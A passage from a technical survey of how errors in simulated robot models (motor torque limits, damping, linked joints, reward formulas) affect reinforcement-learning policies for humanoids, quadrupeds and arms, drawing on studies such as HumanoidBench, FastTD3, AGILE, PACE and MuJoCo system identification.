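The H1 has 19 motors, two more than Gym's Humanoid. Unitree lists it at about 180 cm and 47 kg and advertises a peak torque density of 189 N·m per kilogram. That figure must refer to the motors, because applied to the whole robot it would mean almost 9,000 N·m. One kilogram of motor would then produce 189 N·m, or 4.0 N·m per kilogram of the H1's body mass, close to Walker2d's 4.2. A real humanoid can therefore be about as strong for its weight as a Gym figure. However, a motor can usually sustain its peak torque only briefly, and if a model file sets that peak as a constant limit,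 a policy can use it for the whole episode.

Nominal values can also contain errors that go unnoticed until a robot moves. In *MJX H1 --> Menagerie?*, kevinzakka (2024) asked a research team to contribute its H1 model to Menagerie. Team member jc-bao replied that the team had ported the H1 from Menagerie and was still validating it on hardware. For the Go2, a Unitree quadruped, the team had found a large gap between simulation and reality under torque control, which it blamed mostly on incorrect damping in Menagerie's file.

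### Two motors at one ankle

In the simulated G1, the ankle has two hinges in series, one for pitch and one for roll, each with its own actuator. On the real robot, two motors move the foot together through linkages. The foot pitches when both motors push the same way and rolls when they push in opposite directions.

Suppose that the linkage has a ratio of 1 and that each motor, A and B, can produce a torque of at most T. Then

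τ_pitch = τ_A + τ_B

τ_roll = τ_A − τ_B

|τ_pitch| + |τ_roll| ≤ 2T

A serial model that allows 2T at each hinge has the correct maximum for each, but it also allows both maximums at once, which would require 2T from motor A alone, twice its limit. On a plot of pitch torque against roll torque, the serial model permits a square and the real ankle a diamond with half the area. In simulation, a policy could learn to stop a diagonal fall by pressing hard on one corner of the foot, but the real ankle would supply only half the torque.

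Both rotors turn in either movement, so each hinge should have twice the armature of a single motor. If the modeler enters the value for one motor, the simulated foot will accelerate too easily. The real linkage's ratio also changes as the foot tilts, so no constant torque limit or armature is exact over the whole range. The next section covers experiments on other robots with linked legs, which give some evidence of how much such simplifications matter.

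### The H1 in HumanoidBench

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang et al., 2024) tests a simulated H1 on 27 tasks, 12 involving movement and 15 involving handling objects. Sferrazza and colleagues adapted the robot model from Unitree's files and attached two Shadow hands from Menagerie. The policy sends 61 target positions 50 times per second. They chose the H1 over Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, partly because policies learned faster on the H1. They attribute this to the H1's simpler mechanism, since Digit has passive joints driven through linkages.

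They also removed the Shadow hands' bulky forearms to make the robot look more human, and acknowledge that the result is not currently realistic. Both parts of the model come from real hardware, but nobody has built the combined robot.

The reward for walking is a product:

r = height × upright × effort × speed

Each factor is at most 1, so the highest possible return over 1,000 steps is 1,000. The height factor is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 metres up, and the upright factor is 1 while the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical. The speed factor is 1 at 1 metre per second or faster. The effort factor never falls below 0.8, so effort can reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

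Multiplying the reward terms removes one fault of Gym's Humanoid, which earns most of its reward by standing still. A motionless H1 earns little or nothing here because the speed factor is close to zero. But the reward has no term for the arms or the feet, and it gives full reward for running when the task is to walk. It also measures forward speed relative to the robot's body, so an H1 running in circles earns as much as one running straight. These possibilities follow from the formula, and Sferrazza and colleagues don't report that any policy used them.

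In the task of moving between thin poles, the reward is the sum of a posture term and a speed term, each weighted one half. A robot can therefore earn about half of the maximum reward by standing still, so the earlier incentive to stand still is also present with a realistic robot model.

Sferrazza and colleagues trained with four algorithms, for about 48 hours per run. The policies stayed below the success threshold on most tasks, so the benchmark mainly recorded failures to learn. Two of the failures do resemble exploits:

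- On the hurdle course, the H1 learned to run at the desired speed but not to jump. It hit the hurdle in a pose that let it steady itself and avoid ending the episode.
- On the high bar, it learned to keep hold of the bar, which also avoids ending the episode, but had trouble swinging its body around.

Either behavior can occur even with accurate physics. In the hurdle task, touching an obstacle cuts the reward to a tenth, so clearing the hurdle would yield more. Sferrazza and colleagues therefore describe this as an exploration problem, in which the policy never jumps often enough to learn the jump's value. The reward design also contributes, since the policy receives full reward during the run-up. The policy observes only the robot's own joint positions and velocities, so it has no direct measurement of the distance to the hurdle.

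In earlier work that Sferrazza and colleagues cite, a reward for moving forward was enough for Gym's Walker2d to learn to jump. Walker2d has only six motors and cannot fall sideways, which also made the jump much easier to find, so the result doesn't show that Walker2d exploited its invented motors.

The running task gives the full reward only at 5 metres per second, while Unitree lists the H1's speed as 3.3, with a "potential" above 5. A policy that learned to run at 5 would earn the same return whether it had found a gait the hardware can perform or relied on torque the motors can't deliver at that speed.

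### What the hands and the collision shapes changed

In HumanoidBench, Sferrazza and colleagues trained the H1 to walk without hands, with working hands, and with hands whose commands they held at zero. The policy has 61 commands with working hands and 19 in the other two cases. Working hands greatly reduced performance. Holding their commands at zero made the policy learn much faster, even though the hands' mass and sensor readings remained. Most of the loss therefore came from the number of commands. A realistic robot with many joints can score lower than a Gym body for this reason alone.

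They also trained a reaching skill on a simpler H1 that had no hands and could collide only at its feet. The policy then worked on the full model in standard MuJoCo. If it had depended on passing an arm through the torso, the full collision shapes would probably have exposed this.

More complete collision shapes can also create an unwanted gait. On GitHub, the user tom57-design described adding a G1 to DIAL-MPC, a controller that plans movements by simulating many possible actions. With collision capsules along the whole leg, the robot walked on its knees and toes. The physics was correct, because knees that can touch the floor can also support the robot. The planner's objective probably didn't penalize knee-walking enough. Letting only the feet collide, as in Playground's joystick task for the Go1, would prevent the knees from supporting the robot.

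### One G1 reward with two algorithms

PPO, the usual algorithm for training robots in simulation, learns from movements its current policy has just made and limits how far each update changes the policy. TD3 is off-policy, meaning it also learns from stored past movements. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with high estimated returns. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sped up TD3 with many parallel simulations and very large batches of data. This version solves a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one graphics card.

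They then trained Playground's G1 to walk with both algorithms. Playground's reward, which includes penalties like those for the Go1, had been tuned for PPO.

| Reward | PPO | FastTD3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned for PPO | natural walk | abrupt arm movements, unfit for hardware |
| Tuned for FastTD3, with stronger penalties | slow training and a walk that is too slow | smooth, stable walk |

In the first row, the body and reward stay fixed, and only one algorithm produces the bad gait. PPO's natural walk therefore didn't show that the reward was sound, because the reward also allowed violent arm movements that PPO didn't settle on. PPO's limited updates may have kept the policy near its calm starting posture, though Seo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggest instead that years of tuning have adapted rewards to PPO.

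The same reasoning applies to errors in a robot model. If the G1 model's shoulder motor were too strong, PPO might never use the excess torque, while a stronger optimizer might rely on it. A claim that a model prevents exploits therefore applies only to the algorithms researchers have tried on it. Comparing a Gym body trained with one algorithm to a Menagerie robot trained with another would confuse the effect of the model with the effect of the algorithm.

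Seo and colleagues conclude that return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. They kept the PPO-tuned reward for their other simulated experiments, so a fast rise in FastTD3's return on the G1 may partly reflect a gait they wouldn't deploy on a robot. They show examples of the four gaits but don't report how often each occurred across training runs, or whether the abrupt gait had a higher return than PPO's walk. If its return was lower, the problem would be partly FastTD3's failure to find a higher-return gait, and the reward would only have discouraged the abrupt gait too weakly.

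Their hardware test also does not settle the G1 question, because it used another humanoid, the Booster T1. The policy controlled only 12 joints, and the arms, waist and head were fixed, so the arms could not flail whatever the reward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) points out this limitation and uses FastTD3 and a related algorithm, FastSAC, to train policies that control all the joints of the G1 and T1. The hardest training setting includes a push to the simulated robots every 1 to 3 seconds.

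### Motor data in mjlab

Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, present a training framework that includes a G1 adapted from Menagerie. Users can keep the actuators in the robot's file or replace them with other models. One is a direct-current motor whose available torque falls with speed, which in its simplest form is

τ_available = τ_stall (1 − speed / no-load speed)

where τ_stall is the torque at standstill. With a stall torque of 100 N·m and a no-load speed of 20 radians per second, the motor can push with only 25 N·m at 15 radians per second. A constant limit of 100 N·m would allow four times as much. The framework can also delay commands, or use a small neural network trained on data from a real actuator.

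The mjlab report gives no armature, gains or action scale for the G1, but an example shows how motor data can determine all three. Assume a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², a gear ratio of 14 and a torque limit of 80 N·m. The armature is then 14² × 0.0001, or about 0.02 kg·m². If the designer wants the joint to respond at 10 Hz (ω = 62.8 radians per second) and counts only the armature as its inertia, the formula used for the Flexiv arm gives

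kp = 0.02 × 62.8² ≈ 79 N·m/rad

To make an output of 1 call for a quarter of the torque limit, the designer sets the action scale (k_a in Playground's formula) to

0.25 × 80 / 79 ≈ 0.25 rad

The effect of an error in the motor data depends on which value is wrong. If the rotor inertia is twice the true value, kp doubles and the action scale halves, so an output of 1 still commands 20 N·m at first, but the joint is too stiff. If the torque limit is twice the true value, the same output commands 40 N·m from the start of training, before the policy has learned to exploit anything.

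Zakka and colleagues train the G1 to follow speed commands, with penalties for rotating the body quickly, building up angular momentum, passing joint limits, changing actions abruptly and letting the feet slip. Their videos show a natural running gait in simulation and on the real robot. They didn't train the G1 with other motor values or without the penalties, so the videos can't show whether the motor values or the penalties produced the gait. Like the Ant task, the framework ends an episode when the simulation produces invalid numbers, and it saves the preceding states for inspection. This check wouldn't catch an engine error that adds a little energy at each stride.

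### Training methods tested in AGILE

*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for training policies for the G1 and the T1 in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator and then checking them in MuJoCo. Its five ablations each add or remove one training method without changing the robot.

| Method | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling rewards by their recent spread | G1 walking | small gain, and almost normal learning when all rewards are 100 times too large |
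| Penalty for outputs that change sharply between similar observations (L2C2) | imitation of a dance | smoother movement and fewer joint-limit violations |
| Termination penalty based on expected reward | T1 standing up | fewer bad endings and less variation between runs |
| Artificial forces that hold the robot up early in training | G1 walking at a set height | faster learning and higher final reward |
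| Mirrored training data | T1 walking | slightly higher reward and a more symmetric gait |

The termination penalty addresses a reward error that was also a risk for the Go1 in the Ant task, where standing still could be penalized more than falling. Suppose a policy's expected reward over the rest of an episode is −10. With a fixed penalty of 5 for falling, it would lose 5 fewer points by falling on purpose. Zhao and colleagues instead set the value of falling to the expected future reward minus an offset of 5, which is −15 here, so the policy does better to continue. This protection depends on the accuracy of the critic, which estimates the future reward.

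Policies with and without L2C2 both ran the dance on the real robot, but the motors oscillated audibly without L2C2. The two policies would have scored the same on a test that counted only completed dances. The main benefit in the mirrored-data test was the symmetric gait, which Zhao and colleagues note does not appear in the reward curve.

### A policy in a second simulator

MuJoCo and Isaac Lab compute contacts differently, so a gait that gains speed from a quirk in how one engine handles foot strikes will probably slow down or fail in the other. Zhao and colleagues ran the same scripted commands in both simulators, including sweeps of walking speed and body height. They found that policies that consistently violated joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed to transfer to MuJoCo, so they trained those policies further. Their first dancing policy also failed in MuJoCo until they added more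 randomization and L2C2.

A failure in the second simulator doesn't prove that a policy exploited the first. The two simulators may order the joints or scale the actions differently, and AGILE exports a file with each policy to prevent such mismatches. The policy may also have overfitted to the first simulator's contact model without gaining any unfair advantage from it.

The check is much weaker against model errors. If both simulators get their masses, damping and torque limits from the same Unitree description, they share any wrong values. For example, a policy might swing the torque on a joint with an inertia of 0.02 kg·m² between 10 and −10 N·m ten times per second. If both files set the damping to 2 N·m·s/rad, the joint reaches 4.2 rad/s in both simulators. If the real damping is 0.5 N·m·s/rad, the real joint reaches 7.4 rad/s. The policy would pass the check in both simulators but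 shake the real robot.

Zhao and colleagues warn of this danger, though not in connection with shared files. A policy can look smooth in simulation because high simulated damping hides its aggressive commands. They therefore penalize abrupt changes in the policy's output directly, which works even when the damping is wrong. When a robot behaves very differently from the simulation, they recommend correcting the simulation rather than adjusting the reward. Changing the damping in the second simulator would test for this damping error only if the new value were closer to the true one.

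The check also doesn't catch reward errors, since walking on the knees or running in circles can work in any engine with the same robot and reward. Videos and measures such as jerk can reveal some of these behaviors if the designer knows what to look for.

All five AGILE tasks ran on hardware, but Zhao and colleagues had no motion-capture system and judged those runs by whether the robot completed the task stably. In MuJoCo, the G1's forward speed was off by 0.07 metres per second on average during a scripted sweep. There is no matching figure for the real G1, so it is unknown how well the MuJoCo result predicts performance on the robot.

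## ANYmal and other legged robots: experiments that change only the simulated model

Several studies of other legged robots come closer to a controlled test than the work on the H1 and G1. The best of them keep the reward fixed and compare policies trained or tested on two versions of one robot's model, usually with different motor models or leg inertia. None appears to have used a Menagerie file, and only one ran any of its tests in MuJoCo. Their results are still relevant to Menagerie's models, which describe motors and legs with the same kinds of values.

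### Failed transfer and exploitation

A policy that falls over on the real robot has failed to transfer, but it may not have benefited in simulation from the modeling error that made it fall. To find out whether it did, researchers need two simulated models, one with the error for training policy A and one with the corrected value for training policy B.

Suppose A earns 100 points in the faulty model and 60 in the corrected one. A relied on the error for 40 of its points, but the error may have raised the achievable return by less than that, because A had no chance to adapt to the corrected model. If B earns 90 points in the corrected model, the error raised the achievable return by only 10. If B earns 120, the error made the task harder, and A could fail on the robot without having exploited anything.

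Most of the studies below ran their policies on a robot but did not test policy A in the corrected simulator, so they provide more evidence about transfer than about exploitation.

### The Minitaur's motors

In an early example, a model error hindered the policy. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a small quadruped, in the Bullet physics engine. Their baseline simulation had no realistic motor model and no delay. Training in it produced no agile gait, and the real robot fell immediately. After they improved the simulation, training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

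Tan and colleagues suspect that Bullet's default motor model was overdamped. If so, the policy failed to transfer even though the motor error made fast movement harder in simulation than on the real robot. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the motor model, because the delay changed at the same time.

A simple motor model makes torque proportional to current, but a real motor's iron core saturates, so each extra ampere adds less torque. Tan and colleagues found that policies trained with the proportional model transferred poorly, and that a more accurate torque-current curve notably improved transfer.

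*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reproduces this problem entirely in simulation, using the same environment. A policy trained to be robust with the proportional model tended to sink to the ground when it ran with the more accurate one. This is the test of policy A in a corrected model, and the robot would be expected to sink if its legs received less torque than in training. The result shows that the policy relied on the error, but relying on it to stand up hardly counts as an exploit.

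The study also tested a policy that can behave in several ways and searches for the behavior that works best in its new environment. This policy transferred successfully even though it had trained with the crude motor model. Adapting the policy can therefore make up for an uncorrected model error.

### A learned motor model for ANYmal

ANYmal, a quadruped of about 50 kg, has springs and high-ratio gears in its joints, so its motors are hard to describe with a few equations. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded data from the real joints and trained a neural network to predict the torque a command produces. They used this actuator network to model each of the 12 motors in their own simulator, which was not MuJoCo.

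A policy trained this way ran 25 percent faster than ANYmal's previous record, and another learned to get up after a fall. The speed record compares the policy with earlier controllers, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the motor model from that of reinforcement learning. A later study at ETH Zurich compared motor models while keeping the training method the same.

### PACE: twenty seconds of data

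In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) use a method they call PACE to fit a robot's model to a short recording of its joint angles. They name NVIDIA's Isaac Gym as the simulator for their single-motor tests, and they don't use Menagerie files.

The researchers first hold the robot's body fixed in the air so that its legs can swing freely. They then command all the joints to follow a wave whose frequency rises, from 0.1 to 2 Hz for ANYmal. About 20 seconds of joint-angle sensor readings are enough, and torque measurements aren't needed. They replay the same commands in 4,096 parallel simulations with different parameter values, and use an evolutionary search to look for the values that minimize the squared difference between simulated and recorded angles.

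The search fits four values for each joint (armature, damping, dry friction and the offset of the angle sensor) and one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49 fitted values, and finding them takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

Bjelonic and colleagues then trained three ANYmal policies with the same rewards and environment. The first used only the robot's URDF file, without a motor model, the second used the current version of the manufacturer's actuator network, and the third used PACE's fitted values. When commanded to walk forward at 1 metre per second, the robot with the URDF-only policy lost control within about 3 seconds and a crane had to catch it. The other two policies walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. The URDF-only policy could still turn on the spot.

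The fitted values suggest why it failed. ANYmal's joints have a damping of about 5 N·m·s/rad, which at their top speed of 8.5 radians per second consumes 42 of the 89 N·m that the motor can produce. Damping also determines how a joint settles. The damping ratio of a joint under PD control is

ζ = (d + kv) / (2 √(kp I))

where d is the joint's own damping and I its total inertia. Bjelonic and colleagues used gains of kp = 85 and kv = 0.6. With an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², taken here as an example, ζ is 0.96 with the fitted damping and 0.10 without any. The real joint would move to its target and stop, while an undamped simulated joint would swing back and forth around it.

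If the URDF leaves out this damping, the simulated joint has more usable torque than the real one but is harder to control. We can't tell from the fall alone whether the policy benefited from the extra torque. Bjelonic and colleagues didn't run the URDF-only policy in the fitted simulator, so we don't know how much return it would have lost there.

### Less randomization and straighter knees

Bjelonic and colleagues trained the PACE policies without randomizing masses, friction losses or motor parameters, but they still varied the ground friction and terrain and pushed the simulated robot. The OP3's policies fell every one or two steps when trained without randomization and pushes, even though the simulated model used measured servo values. One possible reason for the difference is that PACE also measures the delay and the sensor offsets, which Haarnoja and colleagues had to randomize. The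 robots and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

The PACE reward has only four terms: following the speed command, saving energy, avoiding collisions and putting the feet down gently. The URDF-only policy had the same reward and fell, so the short reward was not enough by itself. The accurate model may have made some of the penalties that other projects need unnecessary, but the energy term still discourages violent effort.

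The fitted model also changed the gait. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, ANYmal walked with straighter knees because it no longer had to cope with randomized dynamics. A straighter knee needs less torque to carry the body because the force from the ground passes closer to the joint, and heat loss in a motor grows with the square of the torque. The energy saving carries over to hardware because the policy relies on a real property of the robot.

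On a running track, the robot's cost of transport (the energy used divided by the product of its weight and the distance travelled) was 1.27, 32 percent lower than the 1.86 in the group's earlier work. This comparison changes more than the simulated model, because the new result comes from an ANYmal D and the old one from an ANYmal C, with a different policy and on a warmer day.

### What the CAD values missed

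Bjelonic and colleagues also checked some CAD values for Tytan, their own 52 kg quadruped. These checks matter for Menagerie because Menagerie's masses and inertias come from similar sources. The researchers let the thigh swing like a pendulum and calculated its inertia from the frequency. The CAD mass was only about 4 percent too low, but the measured inertia around the center of mass was 0.079 kg·m², more than three times the CAD value of 0.023. The measurement's uncertainty is large, at 0.032, but even the lower end of the range is about twice the CAD value.

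This error affected the armature that PACE fitted. For one hip joint, the value was 0.106 kg·m², about four times what the rotor and the motor's firmware should contribute. The search had no parameter for the thigh's inertia, so it apparently added the missing inertia to the armature. The simulated joint then moves correctly, but a modeler who later corrected the thigh's inertia and kept the fitted armature would count the same inertia twice.

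### Legs with linked motors

A serial model can misrepresent two motors that move a joint together, as with the G1's ankle. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, measured the effect of a similar simplification on a quadruped. They worked in a simulator based on NVIDIA's Isaac, not in MuJoCo.

In each leg of their robot, the knee motor sits near the hip and moves the shin through a linkage. Let h be the speed of the hip joint and k the speed of the knee joint relative to the thigh. The hip motor turns with h, but the knee motor turns with h + k. If both rotors have inertia J at the joint, their kinetic energy is

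real leg: ½ J h² + ½ J (h + k)²

serial model: ½ J h² + ½ J k²

Hong and colleagues measured J as 0.0162 kg·m². With this value, when the hip swings at 10 radians per second and the knee stays at a fixed angle, the real rotors have 1.62 joules of kinetic energy and the modeled ones 0.81, so the model makes this movement too easy. If the knee turns at the same speed in the opposite direction, the two energies are reversed and the model makes the movement too hard. Training could therefore favor swinging the whole leg with a stiff knee, although Hong and colleagues don't report such a gait.

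They corrected the model by adding first the missing coupling between the rotors and then the inertia of the linkage. For the walking test, they changed only the simulator model and the randomization of the leg's links, and kept the reward, observations, actions, network, training settings and commands the same. The robot walked in a circle at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second while turning at 0.8 radians per second.

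| Simulated leg | Randomization of leg mass and inertia | Gap between simulated and real speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial model | 5 percent each way | 17.3% |
| Serial model | 30 percent for mass, 50 percent for inertia | 21.5% |
| Rotor coupling corrected | 5 percent each way | 15.7% |
| Rotor coupling and linkage corrected | 5 percent each way | 9.9% |

The gap is the average difference as a percentage of the command, with forward speed and turning rate weighted equally. Each value is an average over five laps on the real robot. Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance differences between policies could account for some of the improvement from 17.3 to 9.9 percent. The improvement is still large compared with the variation between laps, which was about one percentage point.

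Heavy randomization made the gap larger. Multiplying a link's inertia by 1.5 makes a leg harder to accelerate, but it doesn't add the missing coupling between the hip and knee motors. The policy therefore trained on many variations of the leg, all of which lacked this coupling.

Another test measured the force under one foot while the robot stood in place and rocked its body. The rocking speed matched the simulation to within 5 percent for every model, but the error in the foot force was 27.1 newtons with the serial model and about 10 newtons with either corrected model. A video would show nearly the same movement with any of the models, so watching a policy isn't enough to find exploits that involve contact forces.

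All of these values measure how closely the simulation matches the robot. The policy trained on the serial model also walked on hardware, and the gap doesn't show whether that policy gained extra return from the missing inertia.

### Torque at speed

Motor limits give the clearest evidence that a policy can gain from a model error. Many robot files set one torque limit for all speeds, but a motor's maximum torque falls as it spins faster because of the opposing voltage described for the OP3's servo. A motor's torque-speed envelope is the set of torque and speed combinations it can reach.

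Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* gives the equation for MuJoCo's newer motor actuator:

τ = (K / R)(v − K ω), limited to ±τ_max

Here v is the voltage, R the resistance of the windings and ω the motor's speed. The motor constant K is both the torque per ampere and the opposing voltage per radian per second.

For Tytan's hip motor, Bjelonic and colleagues list a K of 0.59, a resistance of 1.04 ohms, a 48-volt supply and a peak torque of 25 N·m. The 5.6:1 gearing raises the peak torque to 140 N·m at the joint. When the joint turns at 10 radians per second, the motor spins at 56 radians per second and generates 33 volts against the supply. The remaining 15 volts drive a current of 14.4 amperes, which produces 8.5 N·m at the motor and 48 N·m at the joint.

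| Joint speed (rad/s) | Fixed limit (N·m) | Motor equation (N·m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 140 | 140 |
| 1.2 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 100 |
| 10 | 140 | 48 |
| 14.5 | 140 | 0 |

At 10 radians per second, a fixed torque limit would let the simulated joint deliver 1,400 watts of mechanical power, while the motor equation allows about 475. The example is approximate because the equation gives the motor a top speed of 81 radians per second, while the table from Bjelonic and colleagues lists 94.

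The envelope restricts only torque in the direction of motion. When the motor brakes, the voltage it generates helps drive the current, so the full 25 N·m remains available. A policy can therefore exploit a fixed torque limit when accelerating a fast-moving leg, but not when braking one.

Heat lowers the curve further. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39 percent per degree, so windings 60 degrees warmer have 23 percent more resistance, and the motor loses about a fifth of its voltage-limited torque. MuJoCo's actuator can include this effect but doesn't represent saturation of the iron core.

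### Running with impossible torque

In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped, in the RaiSim simulator without the torque-speed envelope, so it could use torques the real motors can't produce. They then ran the same policy with the envelope on and compared its average reward in the two conditions.

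Below 3 metres per second, the policy lost no reward because it had stayed within the real motors' limits. From 4 metres per second it lost reward, and the loss grew with speed. The policy, reward and simulator were the same in both runs, so the result shows directly that, at the higher speeds, the policy had been earning reward with torque the real motors could not supply.

The loss doesn't measure how much the error helped the policy, because the policy had never trained with the envelope. A policy that did train with it ran at 6.5 metres per second on a real treadmill, so fast running evidently didn't require the impossible torque. Shin and colleagues also gave the robot lighter feet and rewarded a symmetrical gait, and both probably helped.

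This error in the torque limit could therefore be harmless under one reward and worth exploiting under another. Playground trained its Go1 policies on flat ground with forward commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, so the motors may never have left their operating envelope. The Ant task rewards the Go1 for every increase in speed, and Farama's robot reached 4.7 metres per second.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared three motor models for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped, in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*. They trained in Isaac Gym with the same reward terms, range of commands and amount of training for each model. The highest speed was 11.0 metres per second without the envelope, 11.7 with a simple motor model and 12.4 with a more detailed one.

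The detailed model accounts for a part of the voltage that produces no torque:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 V / √3)²

V is the supply voltage. The voltage v_q drives the current that produces torque, and v_d offsets a magnetic effect that grows with both speed and torque. The simple model sets v_d to zero, so it allows too much torque at high speed. MuJoCo's motor equation makes a similar simplification.

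The tighter limit led to a faster robot, probably because the policy learned to run with the torque it would actually have instead of issuing commands that the motors could not follow. Tao and colleagues credit the motor model with preventing "non-physical policy exploitation", but top speed measures this only indirectly, and their comparison doesn't include a count of movements that relied on more torque than the motors could produce.

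A simulation can model each motor's envelope accurately and still omit the limit of the battery they share. In another PACE experiment, ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 on the real robot, where the battery could supply no more than 32 amperes. At 48 volts, that is about 1,500 watts for the whole robot, which is as much as two joints would need at their maximum torque and speed. The fitted joint parameters were good enough for the robot to run, but the policy had earned reward for a speed it could reach only because the simulation had no battery limit. Playground's cutoff on total power addresses this kind of error.

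### Random torques instead of a better model

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train the policy to cope with errors. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid weighing about 100 kg. They trained in Isaac Gym and ran some of their tests in MuJoCo.

Their method is based on the observation that changing a parameter has the same effect as adding a torque. If a joint's inertia is 0.12 kg·m² instead of 0.10, then at an acceleration of 50 radians per second squared it behaves as if a torque of 1 N·m were holding it back. Domain randomization therefore in effect adds torques, but only the kinds that the simulator's parameters can produce. Randomizing the armature, for example, can't reproduce the effect of a spring in the gears.

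Cha and colleagues instead generate the torques with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They give the network new random weights at the start of each episode and never train it. It can add a torque of up to 50 N·m at each joint and a force of up to 80 N at the body. Half of the simulated robots receive no added torques, so the policy can still learn a proper gait.

They compared this with ordinary domain randomization and with a simpler method that adds random torques without regard to the robot's state.

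| Test | Domain randomization | Simple random torques | Network torques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuJoCo, springs added to the joints, 0.8 m/s commanded | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| MuJoCo, soft and rough ground with altered feet, 60 seconds | 0 of 3 policies stayed up | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Isaac Gym, wider randomization than in training | 89.5% success | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | all policies fell | some succeeded | all succeeded |

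The soft-ground test used a contact time constant of 0.1 seconds in MuJoCo, five times the default. By the resting-depth formula, a body would sink about a centimetre into this floor, compared with 0.4 millimetres at the default setting. The training with network torques included no floor this soft, so the resulting policy evidently didn't depend on the training simulator's exact contact settings.

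On the ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods followed commands about equally well. The comparison with added springs may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the policy trained with domain randomization reached only 0.42 metres per second even without the springs. Tuning that policy better might have narrowed the difference.

Random torques should discourage exploits that require precise conditions, such as balancing on an edge of a badly modeled foot. They are less suited to an error that always helps the policy. Suppose a real joint can produce 100 N·m and the model allows 200. Even if the network subtracts its maximum of 50, the policy still has 150 N·m, 50% more than the real motor can produce. The unperturbed half of the simulated robots can use the full 200. Cha and colleagues did not test a simulated motor that was stronger than the real one.

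Researchers can also both correct the model and perturb it. Hong and colleagues recommend restoring the robot's known structure first, then randomizing whatever remains uncertain. In the joint example, that would mean setting the limit to 100 N·m before adding random torques.

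## Robot arms and hands: calibration, torque limits and contact

Like legs, arms and hands have motors, links and joints to model, but they also handle objects that the robot's model file doesn't describe. An error can therefore be in the model of the robot, the model of the object, or the way the engine computes contact between them.

### Fitting the YAM arm to a recording

YAM is a low-cost arm with six joints. It has no torque sensors and estimates each joint's torque from the current in its motor. Zakka used it to test the system identification toolbox that comes with MuJoCo. The user chooses which values in the MJCF file to fit, sets a lower and an upper bound for each, and supplies a recording of the real robot. The toolbox then solves a bounded nonlinear least-squares problem:

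minimize ½ ‖ȳ(θ) − y‖² subject to θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max

Here θ holds the robot's unknown parameters (not the policy's), y the recorded sensor readings, and ȳ(θ) the readings that the simulated robot produces under the same commands. The difference r = ȳ(θ) − y is the residual. The toolbox changes each parameter slightly, reruns the simulation and notes how far every reading moves. These sensitivities form a matrix J, and the next step of the search is

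Δθ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ r

The reruns are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a problem with tens of parameters usually converges in seconds.

The matrix H = JᵀJ also shows how well the recording determines each parameter. If λ_k are its eigenvalues, v_k its eigenvectors and σ² the variance of the sensor noise, the variance of the i-th fitted parameter is roughly

σ² Σ_k (v_k,i)² / λ_k

An eigenvalue of zero means that some combination of parameters can change without affecting the readings. For example, if a link moves slowly, the recording can determine only the product of its mass and the distance from the joint to its center of mass. Doubling the mass and halving the distance would leave the readings unchanged. The toolbox looks for such combinations and gives the parameters involved a very large or infinite confidence interval. Using the pseudo-inverse of H, a common shortcut, leaves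 out the terms with zero eigenvalues and makes the intervals far too narrow.

For the YAM recording, each joint followed a wave whose frequency rose from 0.01 to 3 Hz. Zakka fitted the link masses, centers of mass, joint friction, armature and sensor delays. On a separate recording, the fitted model's peak error in predicted torque was about a third smaller than the CAD-based model's.

The main test was gravity compensation, in which the motors apply just enough torque to hold the arm still. Zakka moved the arm to 50 poses and held each for two seconds with PD feedback plus the torques the model predicted. Zakka then switched off the feedback, and the end of the arm drifted by the following average distances.

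| Model used for the holding torques | Drift |
| --- | --- |
| CAD-based | 444 mm |
| CAD-based, with all torques multiplied by 1.3 | 1.7 mm |
| Identified | 0.41 mm |

Identification reduced the drift about a thousandfold, but most of that gain didn't require the toolbox. The arm's designers had already found the factor of 1.3 with external measuring equipment, and applying that factor alone reduces the drift from 443.6 to 1.3 millimetres. Identification then cut the remaining drift to a quarter, mainly by correcting the second joint. In Zakka's comparison, three of the five joints had slightly larger errors after identification than with the designers' factor.

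Dry friction probably makes the contrast look larger than the underlying error. A joint stays still while the leftover torque is below its static friction and starts to fall once the torque exceeds it. A torque error of 30 percent can therefore cause half a metre of drift, while an error of a few percent may cause almost none.

### Centers of mass outside the links

Some of the fitted centers of mass lay outside the physical shape of their links. Zakka concludes that the optimizer shifted them to compensate for effects missing from the model, most likely in the motors and in the relation between current and torque. The toolbox can fit a torque factor for each motor, but Zakka doesn't list one among the parameters fitted for YAM.

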